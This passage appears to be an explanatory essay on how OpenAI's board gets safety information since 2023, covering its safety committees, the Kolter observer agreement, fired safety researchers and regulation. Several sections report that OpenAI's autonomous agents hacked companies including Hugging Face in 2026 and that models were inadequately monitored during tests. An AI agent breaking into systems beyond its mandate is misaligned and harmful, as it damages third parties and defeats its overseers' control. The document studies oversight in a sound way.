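He describes a more cooperative board than the remedies above suggest. According to Sarkari Forms, he testified that a board and its chief executive "need to be partnering, working together" on the mission. That may be harder when directors open files at random and talk to staff behind the chief executive's back. But few chief executives feel insulted by an annual financial audit, because every sizable company has one. If OpenAI's directors had begun routine records checks in 2019, the checks would not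 have implied anything about Altman, whereas starting them in the autumn of 2023 would have looked like an accusation.

### Who has supplied the information since 2023

OpenAI has changed its safety committees and frameworks several times since the firing. For the directors, the most important difference among these arrangements is where their information comes from.

The clearest improvement was the December 2023 framework, under which the new Safety Advisory Group reports to the board as well as to executives. ETV Bharat quoted OpenAI's plan to send the reports to both "concurrently", which means that executives can't hold a report back or describe it to the board in their own words first.

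OpenAI also promised to evaluate its leading models every time the effective computing power used to train them doubled. This fixed trigger doesn't depend on anyone thinking a model important. But it is tied to training, not release, so it would not have required an evaluation when ChatGPT put an existing kind of model in front of a much larger public.

The advisory group's members come from different parts of OpenAI, so management still employs the people who write the reports. Sending a report to leadership and the board at the same time protects it only once it is written. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, described the group as making recommendations to leadership and did not mention the board's copy. The paper was a short summary for a summit in Paris, so the omission may mean nothing.

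The same paper described the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that OpenAI formed in May 2024. It oversees "major model releases" and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The 2023 board had no committee with that power. Altman was a member at first but left later that year, which seems an obvious correction, because a chief executive should not sit on the committee that checks what he tells the board. It is still unclear who decides which releases count as "major".

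The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, which should make him harder to mislead about a technical review than most directors. He told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has never found a problem or has dealt with several in private.

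When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had Kolter's role written into an agreement with the company. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the new for-profit corporation's board. The agreement gives him "full observation rights" at the for-profit board's meetings and access to the information that board receives about AI safety decisions.

Kolter may see whatever the for-profit board sees, which addresses the danger that the for-profit's directors might know something the nonprofit's directors do not. It doesn't address the problem of 2023, because if executives tell the for-profit board nothing about an incident, he won't learn about it through this access. A right to question the staff who run the safety reviews would help him more than a seat at the meetings.

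Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter, provided that the committee could hire its own staff. Otherwise, he warned, the commitments might "just be the words on paper". Calvin is a critic of OpenAI, which sent a subpoena to his home during the Musk lawsuit, so his approval of Kolter probably counts for more than his doubts. But his doubt about staff is a good one, because four part-time directors without their own staff have to rely on summaries that other people choose to write.

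OpenAI also has fewer people working mainly on long-term risk, who would be natural sources of information for a committee like this. Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified for Musk, said OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which studied how to prepare for very advanced AI, and would disband another long-term safety team. According to Sarkari Forms, about half her colleagues left the company. She had also been concerned that the first replacement directors after the firing, who joined before Kolter, did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

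### The Hugging Face investigation and three dismissals

The arrangements had their hardest test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, hacked into several companies. The most serious attack was on Hugging Face, a software company. OpenAI let outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine internal records of that attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, their report showed the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved.

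OpenAI's directors did not have this source of information in 2023. The investigators read the records, did not work for Altman, and published what they found, so the directors could read it at the same time as everybody else. However, OpenAI chose to let them in, and did so only after the damage was done. The investigators also called their own work "brief". In August, members of Congress complained in a letter to OpenAI, quoted by The Next Web, that the company had "yet to release the relevant logs". Without those logs, outside readers could not check the investigators' conclusions.

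In October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about warnings reported by The New York Times. They said two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the lawmakers, executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the lawmakers, OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

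If the account is right, staff knew about a risk and told their managers, as a company would want. It is not publicly known whether anyone then told the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could have asked for better monitoring before the tests continued if it had known. If no one told it, the India problem had recurred despite three years of reform. At the end of October, OpenAI said that new monitoring software, run over records of the attack, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. A system usually does better on an incident its designers already know about than on the next one. Still, automatic alerts to the committee as well as to executives would be useful, since no one would have to decide to send them.

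OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, Mikita Balesni worked on detecting misbehaviour in models, and Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In October they sent a public letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council.

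Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had worked with outsiders within the company's norms at the time, and that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They recommended that OpenAI keep the promise Altman made on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. They also recommended that it preserve its ability to monitor how its models reason, and support open discussion between its own safety researchers and outside ones, with clear rules on what staff may share.

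OpenAI defended the dismissals, saying that a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). KJZZ reported that OpenAI said they had done so more than once, and not only in dealing with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo, the company said that it strongly agreed with their recommendations and does not "terminate employees for raising concerns".

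The two sides disagree about facts that outsiders can't check. OpenAI reportedly looked at the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. That could be a sign of leaking, or of ordinary caution. The researchers say they never shared confidential information. Wang says she was dismissed over access to an executive's inbox that she had asked IT staff to remove. Korbak said OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally, with no details of what he had said to METR or when.

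OpenAI may well have had good grounds for the dismissals. A company that invites investigators in still needs rules about what its staff tell them, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing those rules "in real time". But even justified dismissals affect what the board learns. Staff who saw them can't check the grounds any better than the public can, so some will conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous. In 2022 Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4, lost his access after he spoke to a director. Both cases made it less attractive for others to take information around management.

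In the letter, Balesni wrote that he had discussed his work with other companies "with board members and the C-suite", meaning the top executives. At least one safety researcher in 2026 was therefore talking to directors as part of his job, which is encouraging because the outside directors seem to have had few such conversations in 2023. The three could also address their complaint to a committee of directors responsible for safety, which nobody at OpenAI could have done in 2022.

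### Better channels or outside rules

Few people argue that internal channels alone are enough for a company like OpenAI. Even Taylor and Summers, who defended Altman in 2024, agreed that AI needs effective regulation. People disagree about how much a well-organised board could do without regulation.

The case for better channels is that a monthly list of releases, copies of the DSB's decisions and a phone number for worried staff would probably have revealed everything the former directors say they missed, except perhaps the India test. The directors also had more power than any regulator was likely to get, because they could dismiss the chief executive. On this view, OpenAI's nonprofit was a sound idea, but its board was badly run.

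Toner and McCauley concluded from their own experience that internal oversight was not enough. BGR summarised their Economist essay as arguing that only outside legislation could save the company from its own excesses. McCauley explained in later testimony that the nonprofit structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. Every internal channel has the same weakness, because the people it is meant to check can usually close it. A board with good information can still fail, as the four directors did in November 2023 when staff and Microsoft would not accept their decision to fire Altman.

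That point about power is strong, but it doesn't show that outsiders would be better informed. Regulators would depend on companies for information too. By the House Democrats' account, OpenAI left the staff warnings out of its reply to Congress. Microsoft falsely told The New York Times that the India test had not involved GPT-4. A regulator without the power to open files and question staff would be in much the same position as OpenAI's outside directors, and would have even less chance of hearing from an employee after a meeting.

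Regulation and internal channels can also work together, as they do in American accounting law. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has made the audit committees of listed companies, not their managers, responsible for hiring and overseeing the outside auditor. The committees must also give employees a confidential way to raise accounting concerns. Congress required boards to have sources of information that managers could not cut off, rather than trying to check every company's books itself. Bonta's agreement with OpenAI is a small step of the same kind. Kolter's observer rights now rest on a promise to a state official, so OpenAI can't quietly withdraw them.

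Toner has come to a similar position, judging by an interview with the podcast Decoder that Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reported in November. Asked whether Altman was trustworthy, she said her view was well known, and that we are in a bad way if our hopes for the future rest on one person being trustworthy. She wanted different structures, and more people with more points of view involved in the decisions. She said she would "of course" vote to dismiss him again. By Infobae's account, she did not present regulation as the only remedy. She thought congressional advisers knew more about AI than people give them credit for, and she criticised some AI safety advocates for underestimating how well society can adapt to dangerous capabilities.

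OpenAI has now promised to admit outside auditors, who are probably the best single addition because they can check the accuracy of records and also look for what is missing from them. Their value to the directors will depend on whom they report to. The Decoder reported that Toner and McCauley complained in 2024 that OpenAI had not shared WilmerHale's report on the firing even inside the company. If the auditors report to executives, the directors will see only what the executives pass on. If the Safety and Security Committee hires the auditors, chooses what they examine and receives their findings first, it will have a source of information that no director had in 2023.
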